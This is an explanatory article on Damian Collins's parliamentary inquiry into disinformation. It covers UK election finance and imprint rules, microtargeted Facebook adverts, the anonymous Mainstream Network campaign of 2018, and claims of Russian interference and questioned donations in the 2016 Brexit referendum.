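# Damian Collins on foreign interference, online political advertising and UK electoral law

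## Collins, his committee's inquiry and the election rules it examined

Damian Collins is a British Conservative politician who chaired the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee from 2016 to 2019. He led its inquiry into disinformation, which ran for more than eighteen months and gave rise to his argument about electoral law. British law has long required people who print election leaflets to put their names on them, and it limits how much a campaign may spend and whose money it may take. Collins held that these safeguards failed once a campaigner could buy adverts on Facebook from anywhere in the world and show them only to a few chosen voters.

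Before entering Parliament, Collins worked at the advertising agency M&C Saatchi. He was MP for Folkestone and Hythe, on the Kent coast, from 6 May 2010 to 30 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for him, and lost the seat at the general election that July. He campaigned to remain in the European Union in the 2016 referendum, but afterwards supported carrying out the result. His position is relevant because much of the inquiry concerned Leave campaigners. In July 2021 he became chair of a joint committee of both Houses on the draft Online Safety Bill, a proposed law on harmful content online. UK Parliament's announcement, *Parliamentary super committee established to examine Online Safety Bill* (2021), credited his earlier inquiry with recommending greater regulation of social media companies. He was then a junior technology minister from 8 July to 27 October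 2022.

A select committee like the one Collins chaired scrutinises a government department. It can summon witnesses and make recommendations, but it cannot change the law. His committee, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, published an Interim Report in July 2018 and a Final Report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, in February 2019. Its members at the time were five Conservatives (including Collins), five Labour MPs and one Scottish National Party MP. A committee's reports belong to all its members, so the Final Report's finding that electoral law was "not fit for purpose" has a cross-party standing that Collins's own speeches and interviews lack.

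### The rules in 2017

Most of the election rules the inquiry examined come from the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, which also created the Electoral Commission, the independent body that regulates party and campaign finance. The Electoral Reform Society's *Reining in the Political 'Wild West'* stresses that Parliament passed the Act before Facebook or Twitter existed. *Political advertising revisited*, by the law professor Michael Harker, describes how the rules worked before they changed in 2022.

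Until 2000 no law capped what a party could spend nationally. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 set a limit of £30,000 for each seat a party contested, or about £19.5 million for a party fighting every seat. The limit applied to the regulated period, which for a general election was the preceding twelve months. Parties then had to report their spending to the Electoral Commission. An older law, the Representation of the People Act 1983, set far lower limits for individual candidates. In 2017 a candidate could spend £8,700 plus between 6 and 9 pence for each elector in the constituency. Parties therefore had good reason to record an advert as national spending even when they aimed it at voters in a few marginal seats, and online targeting made this easier.

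Non-party campaigners (people or groups that campaign without standing candidates) had to register once they spent more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, during the regulated period. Only those based in the UK could register. Parties and registered campaigners could take donations above £500 only from a permissible donor, broadly a person registered to vote in the UK or an organisation based there. Under the separate limits for the 2016 referendum, each of the two lead campaigns could spend up to £7 million and other registered campaigners up to £700,000.

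The Act kept foreign money out of larger donations but did not explicitly ban foreign spending. Someone abroad who bought election adverts directly, and stayed below the registration threshold, broke no specific rule of electoral law. This hardly mattered in 2000, when foreign buyers had few ways of advertising to British voters, but by 2017 they could do so cheaply. The penalties were also a weak deterrent, since the Electoral Commission could fine an offender at most £20,000 and had to leave criminal offences to the police.

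Collins returned most often to the rule on imprints. Printed election material had to carry the names and addresses of its printer, its promoter and anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it. This applied to everyone, registered or not, however little they had spent. Online material needed no imprint. The Electoral Commission had been asking for one since 2003, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The need to rein in the ‘online wild west’*, but it had been tried only once, at the 2014 Scottish independence referendum. Harker explains that the Scottish rule covered any material "relating to" the referendum and caused considerable confusion about whether it applied to ordinary people giving their opinions on social media. UK ministers already had a power under the 2000 Act to extend the imprint rule to digital media, but had not used it.

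Parliament has banned political advertising on television and radio since commercial television began in 1954, and parties receive free broadcasts instead. Nobody regulated the claims in political adverts elsewhere. The Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's own regulator, checks commercial adverts for misleading statements but does not check political ones. Guy Parker, its chief executive, told the committee that the parties and big campaign groups "have never agreed to comply with our advertising codes". Its remit included non-broadcast political adverts until October 1999. The change followed worries after the 1997 election that rulings for or against a party would damage the system's reputation for impartiality, according to the article *Commons says regulating political advertising would inhibit freedom of expression and democracy*.

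The Electoral Commission wrote in 2018 that digital campaigning "does not escape our current regulatory system" (*Improvements are needed to ensure transparency for voters in a digital age*, an article for the Committee on Standards in Public Life's blog). A party that bought Facebook adverts during the regulated period had to count the cost towards its spending limit and declare it. But the spending return had no separate category for digital campaigning, so the cost could go unnoticed under headings such as market research. Voters who saw an advert also had no legal right to know who had placed it.

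### How a microtargeted advert reaches a voter

Parties sorted voters into groups long before the internet. Microtargeting does this much faster and with much more information, using personal data to show different political messages to small, chosen groups. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, traced the process in *Democracy disrupted* (2018).

Parties start with the electoral register, which gives them the names and addresses of about 40 million voters. A "marked" version shows who voted in past elections, but not how they voted. Parties add what canvassers hear on the doorstep, survey answers, and information from data brokers, such as where a person shops or which newspaper they read. Labour told the ICO that it had used Emma's Diary, an advice service for pregnant women. All three main parties had also used software to guess voters' ethnicity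 and age from their names. The party, or an analytics company working for it, then builds a model that estimates how likely each person is to support the party and how likely they are to vote at all.

The campaigner now has to find the right people on Facebook. It can pick traits from a menu, such as age, location, job and interests, or upload a list of email addresses or telephone numbers, which Facebook matches against its accounts to form a "custom audience". It can also ask for a "lookalike audience" of other users who resemble the people on the list, and so reach voters whose details it has never held. The campaigner can try several versions of a message and keep the one that gets the best response. Facebook then shows the advert to the selected users.

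The result is a dark advert, which only the people targeted can see. Recipients cannot tell who else received it or what the campaign told other people. The campaigner knows the message, the price and the targeting criteria, but Facebook gives it only an approximate audience size and no names. Facebook holds the record of delivery. Rival parties, journalists and the Electoral Commission see nothing unless a recipient shares the advert, or the campaigner or Facebook discloses it. A leaflet is much harder to hide, because a single copy delivered to the wrong address can expose it. With dark adverts, a campaign can promise one thing to pensioners and the opposite to students with little risk that anyone will compare the two.

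Facebook users could open a menu on an advert and select "Why am I seeing this?", and could look up the custom audiences that included them. The ICO nevertheless concluded that the company had not been open enough for users to understand how and why a party might target them. The controls were hard to find, and Facebook had not made it clear that political advertising would appear on the platform.

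Parties' direct spending on Facebook adverts rose from about £1.3 million at the 2015 general election to £3.2 million in 2017, according to Electoral Commission figures, while Google received about £1 million in 2017. These sums are for national campaigns and exclude spending by local candidates. Facebook accounted for only about 8 per cent of the £39.1 million that registered parties spent in 2017. If only campaigners' advertising budgets are counted, the digital share in 2017 was at least 42.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent six years earlier, according to Electoral Commission data that Harker cites.

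The evidence that targeted political adverts influence voters is thinner than press coverage at the time suggested. Harker warns against assuming or exaggerating the harms, and says it is debated whether profiling voters by personality works. Microtargeting may help small parties by making it cheaper to reach potential supporters. Disclosure can still be justified because the public could not inspect the adverts, whether or not they changed any votes.

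### The inquiry

The committee began by examining how hoaxers and propagandists spread false stories on social media. According to the Jersey Evening Post's guide to the Interim Report, the inquiry then widened to cover the power of technology companies, the manipulation of voters and possible Russian influence in the 2016 referendum. The official timeline, UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, dates the inquiry from 15 September 2017 to 16 July 2019. By the time of the Final Report, the committee had held 23 oral evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses, asked them more than 4,350 questions and received over 170 written submissions.

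The committee used its powers to compel Six4Three, an app developer in a legal dispute with Facebook, to hand over internal Facebook documents, even though a foreign court had sealed them. It could not get Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, to give oral evidence. He refused even after the House of Commons ordered him to agree a date, and the House referred the matter to its Committee of Privileges in June 2018.

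No such order could reach Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, while he stayed out of the country. Collins tried to make refusing more politically damaging by inviting parliamentarians from abroad to sit with his own members as an "International Grand Committee". The UK Parliament timeline shows that he wrote to Zuckerberg on 31 October and 7 November 2018 about giving evidence, and that Rebecca Stimson, a Facebook employee, replied both times. The Grand Committee sent a further letter on 19 November. Zuckerberg refused three times in all, and Facebook sent Richard Allan, a vice president for policy, in his place. On 27 November, a panel of 24 representatives from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the UK took evidence in London for seven hours.

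In *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019), its online summary of the Final Report, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee accused Zuckerberg of showing "contempt" for both bodies. The committee also noted in the Final Report that he had found time to respond on his own Facebook page within four hours of its publishing the Six4Three documents. If Facebook holds the only full record of who saw which advert, and a parliamentary committee cannot get its chief executive to appear, then voluntary disclosure is a weak foundation for election rules.

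### Collins's two principles

Collins told the New Statesman shortly before the December 2019 general election that electoral law protected democracy in two ways, through accurate records of campaign spending and through transparency. "We need to know who is saying what," he said. He argued that technology "kicks away those two things".

Collins set out his principles more fully in a speech on 8 July 2021 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Election Campaign Finances* (2021). He named them as "transparency of funding and transparency in campaigning", and argued that Parliament should extend both from print to the internet. His position on funding had shifted slightly since 2019, and he was now less concerned with how much a campaign spent than with where its money came from, which is harder to establish.

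Collins began his argument with printed leaflets. He said that candidates who put their name or party logo on a leaflet take on "personal jeopardy", because voters can hold them responsible for what it says. He said print also had "safety brakes", because newspaper editors are liable for the adverts they publish and printers are in some cases liable for the leaflets they print. A dishonest campaigner therefore had to get past someone who risked liability. He argued that digital systems lacked the same transparency, but admitted that anonymous leaflets had appeared at recent by-elections and that the problem was not purely online.

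Few people in government disputed the premise. The day before the speech, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, had published its own review, *Regulating Election Finance* (2021). The committee's chair, Lord Evans, wrote in the foreword that digital campaigning had made it harder to track how much campaigners were spending, on what and where. The UK government also accepted that campaigning had changed significantly since the Acts of 1983 and 2000. The disagreement was over how much new law the change required.

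Collins did not ask the state to judge whether political claims were true. He told MPs that it was "very difficult to regulate political opinions", because politicians can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. He was stricter with the platforms, and had said in 2019 that Facebook "should not be accepting money to promote lies during elections".

Extending the imprint is the easier of the two principles to put into law, at least for paid adverts, because the buyer supplies a name and the platform displays it. But an imprint identifies the promoter, which may be a company set up last month with somebody else's money. Collins was most worried by groups outside the parties, which have no logo to protect and can campaign all year round. He reminded MPs that the Information Commissioner had said it could be hard to find the real source of an advert placed by a newly created organisation.

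## Anonymous adverts: the Mainstream Network campaign of 2018

In July 2018 Theresa May's cabinet agreed at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house, on a Brexit plan that many Leave supporters thought would tie Britain too closely to the European Union. Facebook users later saw adverts urging them to tell their MP to "bin Chequers". The adverts came from Mainstream Network, a website that called itself a news and media organisation but named no owner, funder or writer. 89up, a communications firm doing research for the committee, found the campaign partly by luck, and its evidence became public on 20 October 2018. Collins returned to the case for months because he could not find out who was spending so heavily to put pressure on MPs.

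### How the adverts worked

The website and its Facebook page dated from November 2017, according to The Herald, and published pro-Brexit news and opinion every day. The site had separate pages on at least 100 MPs, including Collins. According to BBC News' *Anonymous Pro-Brexit ads on Facebook say 'bin Chequers'*, clicking on an advert led to a page about the user's constituency and MP. A second click opened a pre-written email to the MP, demanding that May drop her plan and "deliver full Brexit". Mainstream Network's address was in the blind-copy field, so the organisers received a copy without the MP knowing.

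Those copies gave the organisers the email addresses of people willing to lobby for a harder Brexit. They could upload the addresses to Facebook as a custom audience and show the same people more adverts. Mike Harris, 89up's chief executive, alleged that collecting addresses in this way was illegal. Data protection law requires organisations to explain how and why they collect personal details, and the site gave no explanation.

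89up estimated that Mainstream Network had spent £257,000 on Facebook in just over ten months of 2018 and had reached 10.9 million users. Both figures are upper limits because, as The Herald pointed out, they assume that every like, comment and share on the page resulted from paid advertising. Harris thought this assumption reasonable because his researchers had seen very little sign of unpaid reach. Later press reports often gave £257,000 as the amount spent, without the caveat.

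If the estimate is roughly right, the Electoral Commission's maximum fine of £20,000 would have been about 8 per cent of the campaign's budget, an amount a wealthy backer could treat as a running cost. The limit applied to each offence, so a campaigner who broke several rules could pay more, as Vote Leave did when the Commission fined it £61,000 in July 2018.

But it is far from clear that Mainstream Network committed any electoral offence. 89up thought it might have broken the rules on non-party campaigners, but the registration and spending requirements in those rules applied only during a regulated period. The next general election was in December 2019, and its twelve-month regulated period began after 89up had submitted its evidence. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told MPs that the Electoral Commission was not looking at campaigns outside election periods. Her own office,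 she said, was "the only game in town", and it could examine only the use of personal data.

Denham gave this evidence on 23 April 2019 to a new sub-committee that Collins had set up to continue the inquiry's work. The transcript, *The Work of the Information Commissioner's Office* (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Disinformation, 2019), contains the fullest official account of the campaign. Denham's deputy, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that investigators had identified about a thousand adverts, which had drawn about a million clicks. The organisers had chosen their audiences by age and postcode, using Facebook's standard targeting options, and had not uploaded a list of contacts.

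Collins had called Mainstream Network "a clearly sophisticated organisation". Denham described its targeting as "relatively unsophisticated", though she warned that the harvested addresses could make later campaigns more precise. Her finding is more troubling in one respect, because anyone with enough money could have run the same campaign without a data scientist or a stolen database.

### The search for the backer

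On 16 October 2018, Facebook announced that political advertisers in the UK would have to prove their identity and location, and that each advert would have to carry a disclaimer saying who had paid for it. Facebook would also keep the adverts in a public archive. Four days later, when the evidence about Mainstream Network's adverts came out, Collins said, "The only people who know who is paying for these adverts is Facebook." The identity checks became compulsory on 7 November. The archive did not include adverts that had run before 16 October, so the public could not look up Mainstream Network's earlier ones.

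In November 2018, Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, told the International Grand Committee that the website had done nothing illegal by running such adverts. He said Facebook knew whose account had placed them and would tell "an entity that can legally require information". According to the UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing, he promised to write to the committee whether or not he could name the people responsible. The committee had still not received the information when it completed its Final Report in February 2019, and it accused Facebook of "bad faith".

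Allan replied on 4 March in *Letter from Richard Allan, Facebook, to the Chair, re Mainstream Network* (2019). The next day, Collins told an audience in London that he understood Facebook had given the information to the Information Commissioner in confidence. "We still don't know who's running those campaigns," he said, as Business Insider (2019) reported.

A month later, the Guardian reported that it had obtained documents linking Mainstream Network to employees of CTF Partners, the lobbying firm run by Sir Lynton Crosby, who had worked on the Conservatives' previous four general election campaigns. According to PoliticsHome's *Hard Brexit Facebook ads targeting MPs*, Mainstream Network shared an administrator from the firm with another apparently grassroots group, Britain's Future. The Week's *Facebook no-deal ads secretly run by Lynton Crosby firm* put the groups' combined spending at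 up to £1 million, more than all the major parties and the government together had spent on Facebook campaigning in the previous six months. Neither account names who funded the adverts.

Denham's office, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could legally demand information and served two formal notices on Facebook. By April 2019 it had identified people involved in running the pages and paying for the adverts, but it was still trying to establish who was behind the payments. Denham told the sub-committee that she would make the investigation public. In October 2020 she sent Parliament a letter, *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence* (2020), which she called her final written account. She did not mention Mainstream Network in the letter or in her answers to questions left over from the April hearing, and two years after the campaign voters still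 had no official answer about who had funded it.

### What the committee recommended

The committee made recommendations on political advertising in both reports, most of which address a gap that this case exposed. In the Final Report it called for a digital imprint, a clear, persistent banner on every paid-for political advert and video showing its source and the advertiser. Collins explained this recommendation in a statement to MPs on 4 April 2019, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th April 2019* (2019), saying that campaigners were exploiting the lack of an imprint rule online.

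The BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, pointed out that a label reading "Paid for by the Mainstream Network" would reveal little about where the money came from. The committee therefore wanted people to be able to see who had uploaded an advert, who had sponsored it and which country it came from. It also told technology companies to deal with buyers who hid behind shell companies. Facebook had already faced the problem of foreign advertising during Ireland's abortion referendum earlier in 2018. The Transparent Referendum Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, had alerted it to significant spending from outside the country on adverts for both sides. Irish law did not cover such spending, so Facebook decided for itself to block foreign adverts. Allan told the Grand Committee that the company would much rather follow rules set by legislators.

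An imprint helps the person who receives an advert, but it does not let anyone else examine the campaign. To make that possible, the committee proposed a repository of adverts that would show who was paying, which organisations were sponsoring each advert and whom they were targeting. It would be independent of the advertising industry and the political parties. With such an archive, 89up would not have needed luck to find Mainstream Network, and the campaign's adverts would not have become unavailable just because they predated a company's change of policy.

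The committee also wanted campaigners' spending returns to have a separate category for digital campaigning. This would have made the parties' online spending easier to see, but Mainstream Network had no obligation to file a return. Two other proposals are more relevant to the case. The committee asked the government to define online political advertising in law, including adverts that no party had sponsored, and to lengthen the regulated period, though it did not say how long the period should be.

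The committee went further on targeting in its first report than in its second. The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a trade body for advertising agencies, had asked for a complete ban on microtargeted political adverts online. In the Interim Report, the committee thought such a ban difficult to advocate and accepted that microtargeting could be useful if campaigners were open about it. It recommended banning microtargeted political adverts to lookalike audiences, which Facebook builds from a campaigner's own list. It also wanted a national minimum for the number of voters who could receive an individual political message, but gave no figure.

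Neither limit is in the Final Report's recommendations on political adverts. The committee asked for full disclosure of how advertisers had targeted people, and told the government to "explore ways of regulating" tools such as Custom Audiences. Denham's later evidence suggests that restricting such tools would have done little to stop Mainstream Network, which had not uploaded a list. A modest minimum audience would probably not have affected the campaign either, because it targeted whole constituencies.

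The harvesting of email addresses required a different remedy. The committee backed the Information Commissioner's proposal for a statutory code of practice on personal data in political campaigning.

### Four powers for the Electoral Commission

The committee asked the government to explore four new powers for the Electoral Commission so that it could enforce the new duties.

The Electoral Commission should be able to compel organisations outside its normal remit, including social media companies, to provide information for its inquiries. This is the best supported of the four proposals. Facebook withheld the names from a parliamentary committee but co-operated with the Information Commissioner, who could legally demand them. With the same power, the Electoral Commission could trace the funding as well as the data. But the public would still not learn the answer if the regulator kept it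 confidential, as happened here.

The committee also proposed replacing the £20,000 limit with fines based on a fixed percentage of turnover. These would be significant for a large company, but a group set up for a single campaign might have no turnover. Such a group would find it harder to avoid a fine based on its campaign spending.

The third proposal would let the Electoral Commission petition a court to overturn an election result because of illegal actions. At the time, only individuals could do so. Petitions are a heavy burden for a private citizen, but the change would draw the regulator into deciding who had won a seat, which would threaten its reputation for impartiality. The Advertising Standards Authority stopped regulating political adverts in 1999 because of a much milder threat of this kind.

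The last power would let the Electoral Commission intervene against, or stop, someone living abroad who was acting illegally in a UK campaign. A British regulator cannot easily make a foreign resident pay a fine or attend an interview. Dipple-Johnstone told the sub-committee that formal requests for legal help between countries could take quite a bit of time, which is a serious problem when a campaign lasts a few weeks. Ordering the platform to stop showing the adverts would be faster. Parliament would first have to make the conduct illegal, however, because electoral law did not explicitly ban foreign spending.

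### Difficulties with the committee's case

Most of these proposals require a workable definition of a political advert. Facebook had told Collins in June 2018 that there was "no universal definition of a political issue advert", and that the idea varied between cultures and countries. The committee suggested looking for agreed types of words that kept appearing in adverts without a party sponsor. Such a list would be easy to evade, and it could also cover a charity's advert asking supporters to write to their MPs about hospital funding. Facebook's rules of October 2018 relied instead on subject matter, covering adverts that featured political figures, parties, elections, legislation before Parliament or past referendums. This is clearer but still includes a lot of ordinary campaigning.

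Collins's comparison with leaflets is also inexact. The imprint rule for print covered election material, but Mainstream Network asked people to lobby their MP about government policy, not to vote for or against anyone. A leaflet with the same wording might have needed no imprint. Parliament would have had to regulate political speech more widely online than in print to cover this campaign. The best reason for doing so is that outsiders can inspect a leaflet much more easily than a dark advert.

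The committee's banner also raises a free speech objection, because it would have applied to every paid-for political advert, however cheap, and some people have good reasons to campaign anonymously, such as fear of harassment or of losing their job. Collins accepted in his April 2019 statement that people "have a right to a political opinion". He objected that voters did not know who was targeting them or who was providing the money. That objection is much stronger against a campaign costing a quarter of a million pounds than against a resident who spends £20 promoting a post about a planning dispute. A spending threshold would protect the resident, although the organisers of a large campaign could try to split it into many small ones. CTF Partners' staff were already running several supposedly separate groups.

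Facebook's new rules improved matters, and the company could argue that they had made legislation less urgent. But a disclaimer showed only the name the advertiser gave. Collins told the sub-committee that another pro-Brexit campaign, We are the 52%, had named an individual who did not seem to have the money to pay for its adverts. Facebook could see when several people were running a page, but the public saw only one name. Denham agreed that this was a weakness of the voluntary system and said that transparency could not be left to an individual company. She added that Facebook might not know who was behind the person buying the adverts. Britain's Future is another example of this weakness. The Ferret's *Revealed* found that the group had spent almost £50,000 on Facebook without declaring its funders or publishing an address.

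Similar cases kept appearing. First Draft's *Brexit Party and Scottish Conservative officials behind Facebook ads attacking Labour* reports that First Draft journalists traced attack adverts on various Facebook pages to a Conservative councillor and a former Liberal Democrat candidate, among others. Shortly before the Final Report appeared, Facebook had made independent checks harder by blocking tools from Who Targets Me?, ProPublica and Mozilla that collected adverts from volunteers' browsers. The committee concluded that researchers no longer had any practical way to audit advertising on the site.

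Even a complete archive of paid adverts would miss unpaid posts. Ian Lucas, a Labour member of the committee, said that a closed Facebook group had falsely accused him of paying for coaches to take people to a march in London. He learned of it only because someone sent him the post. The committee acknowledged that unpaid campaigns and Facebook groups could influence elections, but it proposed no remedy for them as specific as the imprint it recommended.

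Much of the alarm about targeted adverts also rested on the belief that they were unusually persuasive. In the Interim Report the committee described the political impact of data analytics and psychological profiling as "profound, but largely unappreciated". Denham's investigation gave less support to that view. She examined the records of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of the 2018 scandal over misused Facebook data, and told Parliament in her October 2020 letter that the company had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools. Some of its staff had worried about what its leaders said publicly about its influence. These findings suggest that the company may have oversold its methods, but they do not measure how targeted adverts affect voters.

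The figures for Mainstream Network do not measure persuasion either. A million clicks show that people responded, but neither 89up nor the Information Commissioner reported how many emails reached MPs or whether any MP voted differently as a result. The campaign could work without changing voters' minds, because it only had to find people who already disliked the Chequers plan and make it easy for them to complain. An MP who received hundreds of identical emails could see that someone had organised them, but not who had paid to do so. Evidence that particular targeting tools change votes matters much more to the argument for banning them than to the argument for disclosure.

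### The government's response

The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the government's reply to its Interim Report on 23 October 2018, three days after the Mainstream Network evidence appeared. Ministers agreed to say "disinformation" instead of "fake news", but the committee complained that they had not properly answered several of its recommendations. It repeated many of them in the Final Report. By then it was waiting for the result of a Cabinet Office consultation, *Protecting the Debate*, which covered intimidation, influence and information in public life.

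Collins had hoped that the government's Online Harms White Paper would turn the inquiry's work into policy. The White Paper, published on 8 April 2019, adopted the committee's ideas of an independent regulator and a duty of care for social media companies, but did not propose action on political advertising. Denham told the sub-committee that she was "surprised and disappointed". She said the Cabinet Office was leading on political advertising, while the White Paper came from the culture department and the Home Office. Lucas suggested that controversy over Brexit was holding ministers back. Denham would not comment on that, but said there was too little legislative time for changes that would protect democratic institutions.

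The government's reply to the Final Report on 9 May did not settle the dispute. On 2 July the committee published a response to the White Paper that vLex's *DCMS Select Committee And ICO Slam Government's Failure* (2019) called "excoriating". The general election of December 2019 then took place without a UK-wide statutory requirement for digital imprints. Denham's office examined campaigners' use of data during that election and advised five organisations on complying with data protection law. Ten months later she told Collins's successor, Julian Knight, that her investigation had confirmed "systemic vulnerabilities in our democratic systems".

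## The 2016 referendum: Russian influence and money of unknown origin

Mainstream Network's adverts concerned government policy two years after Britain had voted to leave the European Union. The committee had graver suspicions about the June 2016 referendum itself. It believed the Russian government had tried to influence the vote, and it wanted to know whether foreign money had reached the Leave campaigns. There is good evidence that Russia tried, but no public evidence that it changed the result. The committee found two very large sums whose origin it could not establish, but no proof that either came from a foreign donor.

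### Russian activity online

The most visible Russian effort was open propaganda by RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik, news outlets owned by the Russian state. The firm 89up, which later discovered Mainstream Network, examined their referendum articles that were shared most between 1 January 2016 and polling day on 23 June, and judged that 261 had a clear bias against the EU. In the Final Report, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee put the reach of those 261 articles on social media at 134 million "potential impressions". The figure was 33 million for everything shared from the website of Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, and 11 million for the website of its unofficial rival, Leave.EU.

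A potential impression is a chance to see a post. Analysts usually work out the total by adding up the followers of every account that shares a link. If ten accounts with 5,000 followers each share an article, that makes 50,000 potential impressions, even if the accounts have mostly the same followers and few of those followers look at the site that day. The total also includes followers abroad and automated accounts. Britain had about 46.5 million registered voters in 2016, so 134 million is nearly three times the electorate and cannot be the number of voters who saw the articles, and it is an even weaker guide to how many changed their minds.

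The comparison with the two campaigns is also less striking than it looks, because it covers what people shared from the campaigns' websites and leaves out paid Facebook adverts, on which Vote Leave spent heavily. The estimated price of buying the same reach ranged widely, from £1.4 million to £4.14 million. The articles that spread furthest were the most hostile to the EU, but this may only mean that people who already disliked the EU enjoyed sharing them.

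According to the Interim Report of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, researchers at Swansea University and the University of California, Berkeley, identified 156,252 Russian Twitter accounts that had posted about Brexit, and counted over 45,000 messages from them in the last 48 hours of the campaign. The timing is suggestive, but even if every message came from a different account, more than two-thirds of the accounts posted nothing about Brexit in those two days. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to ordinary Russians with opinions about Brexit rather than to the Russian state.

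Twitter could identify state-backed accounts more reliably than outside researchers because it held data they lacked. In October 2018 it released the tweets of 3,841 accounts it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation that ran fake social media accounts. The committee noted in the Final Report that these accounts had tried to influence votes in several countries, including the UK. This is better evidence of a Russian operation than the Swansea and Berkeley count, but it involves about a fortieth as many accounts, spread across the world.

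In January 2018, after months of pressure from the committee, Facebook agreed to extend its investigation of Russian activity in the 2016 US presidential election to the referendum. It reported that the Internet Research Agency had bought three adverts in the days before the vote, for $0.97. In the United States, Russians had run over 3,000 adverts to promote 120 Facebook pages, in a campaign that reached 126 million people. But the British search covered only accounts that Facebook had already linked to the agency during its American investigation, and it left out unpaid posts, as the committee pointed out in the Interim Report.

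A year later Facebook removed 289 pages and 75 accounts that Sputnik employees had run while posing as independent publishers. The pages and accounts had about 790,000 followers and had spent around $135,000 on adverts since October 2013. Their audiences were mainly in eastern Europe and Central Asia, so they are not evidence about the referendum. But they had operated for more than five years, and a search limited to the Internet Research Agency's accounts would have missed them.

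The committee also accused Facebook of deceiving it. Simon Milner, one of the company's policy directors, had said in February 2018 that there was "no suggestion" of outsiders funding lots of campaigns in recent British votes. The committee concluded that he had misled it, based on a New York Times article about Russian activity in the American election and the internal documents it had obtained from Six4Three. Collins had raised one of these documents at the International Grand Committee. In it, a Facebook engineer warned in October 2014 that users with Russian internet addresses were taking more than 3 billion data points a day from the site. Facebook released further emails to show that its engineers had checked and found no Russian interference, though the committee doubted that they could have been sure within an hour. Neither the article nor the documents concerned adverts in a British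 vote, which was the subject of Milner's answer. They suggest that Facebook knew more about Russian activity than it had volunteered, but they do not show that his statement about Britain was false.

The evidence about stolen or misused data is thinner still. The Information Commissioner's Office found that someone using Russian internet addresses had accessed systems connected with Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who had harvested Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, passed this to the National Crime Agency because it lay outside her remit. An internet address shows only where a connection seems to come from, and her deputy linked some of these addresses to Tor, a network that hides users' identities. When Denham closed her investigation in October 2020, she reported finding no further evidence in Cambridge Analytica's files of Russian involvement.

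### The argument over "successful" interference

In their October 2018 reply to the Interim Report, ministers said they had not seen evidence of "successful use of disinformation by foreign actors" to influence British democracy. The next day the committee asked Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, what "successful" meant. He said the government had seen nothing to persuade it that Russian interference had had a "material impact" on how people voted, but added that "it is not that they have not tried".

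The committee replied in the Final Report that nobody could define "successful" in retrospect, and that the attempts were worrying enough whatever their effect. Success is indeed extremely hard to establish. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so Russia would have had to switch roughly 635,000 voters from Remain to Leave to change the outcome. The ballot is secret, voters saw countless other messages, and researchers have no comparable group of voters whom the Russian material did not reach.

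That difficulty also limits the committee's case. The committee wrote of "strong evidence that points to hostile state actors influencing democratic processes", but the research it cited describes attempts to influence attitudes. An inquiry could not have settled whether the attempts worked, but it could have found out which accounts Russia controlled, how many British users saw their posts and who paid, because the platforms held much of that information.

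The committee therefore asked for an independent investigation of disinformation, funding and data sharing in the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the 2016 referendum and the 2017 general election. The investigators would have needed official powers, as the Scottish vote shows. Ben Nimmo, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, had found Twitter accounts that questioned the vote's legitimacy and behaved like known Russian trolls. He could not tell from public data alone whether the accounts were part of a Russian operation or belonged to people acting independently.

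The committee also suspected ministers of a double standard. They had readily blamed Russia for at least 38 false stories about the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, but were reluctant to accept evidence about the referendum. The committee told them to report the position "uninfluenced by the political implications". But the cases differ, because the government could follow the Salisbury stories as they appeared, during a criminal investigation, whereas for 2016 it would have had to look for evidence afterwards.

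Not all of the committee's own evidence was strong. The committee reported that over 63 per cent of the online views of the government's reply in the month after publication came from abroad, more than half of them from Russia, and said this demonstrated "very clear interest from Russia" in its work. The web page had 1,290 unique views by the end of November 2018, so roughly 400 came from Russia. A handful of newsrooms and research institutes could have produced that many.

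### Arron Banks and the £8.4 million

Arron Banks, an insurance businessman and co-founder of Leave.EU, reportedly gave £8.4 million to the Leave cause, allegedly the largest donation to a political campaign in British history. The committee questioned whether the money was his. The National Crime Agency investigated and announced in September 2019 that it had found no evidence of any criminal offence by Banks, Leave.EU or the others referred to it.

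The committee first became suspicious because Banks had discussed business ventures at a series of meetings with Russian embassy staff. In the Interim Report it accused him and his colleague Andy Wigmore of misleading it about the number of meetings, and of walking out of a hearing to avoid questions about them. It also doubted the extent of his wealth. But it said only that it was "unclear" whether he had profited from business deals arising from the meetings, and it produced no evidence that Russian money had reached Leave.EU.

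It also obtained a 2015 email in which Banks asked for Cambridge Analytica to devise a strategy for raising money in the United States from people with family ties to Britain. The email does not show that Leave.EU received any American money.

The Electoral Commission referred the case to the National Crime Agency on 1 November 2018. It suspected that Banks was not the "true source" of £2 million that he and his insurance companies had reportedly lent to Better for the Country, the company that ran Leave.EU, or of a further £6 million reportedly from him alone.

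The National Crime Agency found that Banks had borrowed money from Rock Holdings, a company he controlled in the Isle of Man, and that he was legally entitled to do so. It had received no evidence that a third party had funded the loans or that Banks had acted for one. The Electoral Commission later accepted the agency's conclusion. The Final Report was published seven months before the agency's findings, so it includes the suspicions about the money but not the result of the investigation.

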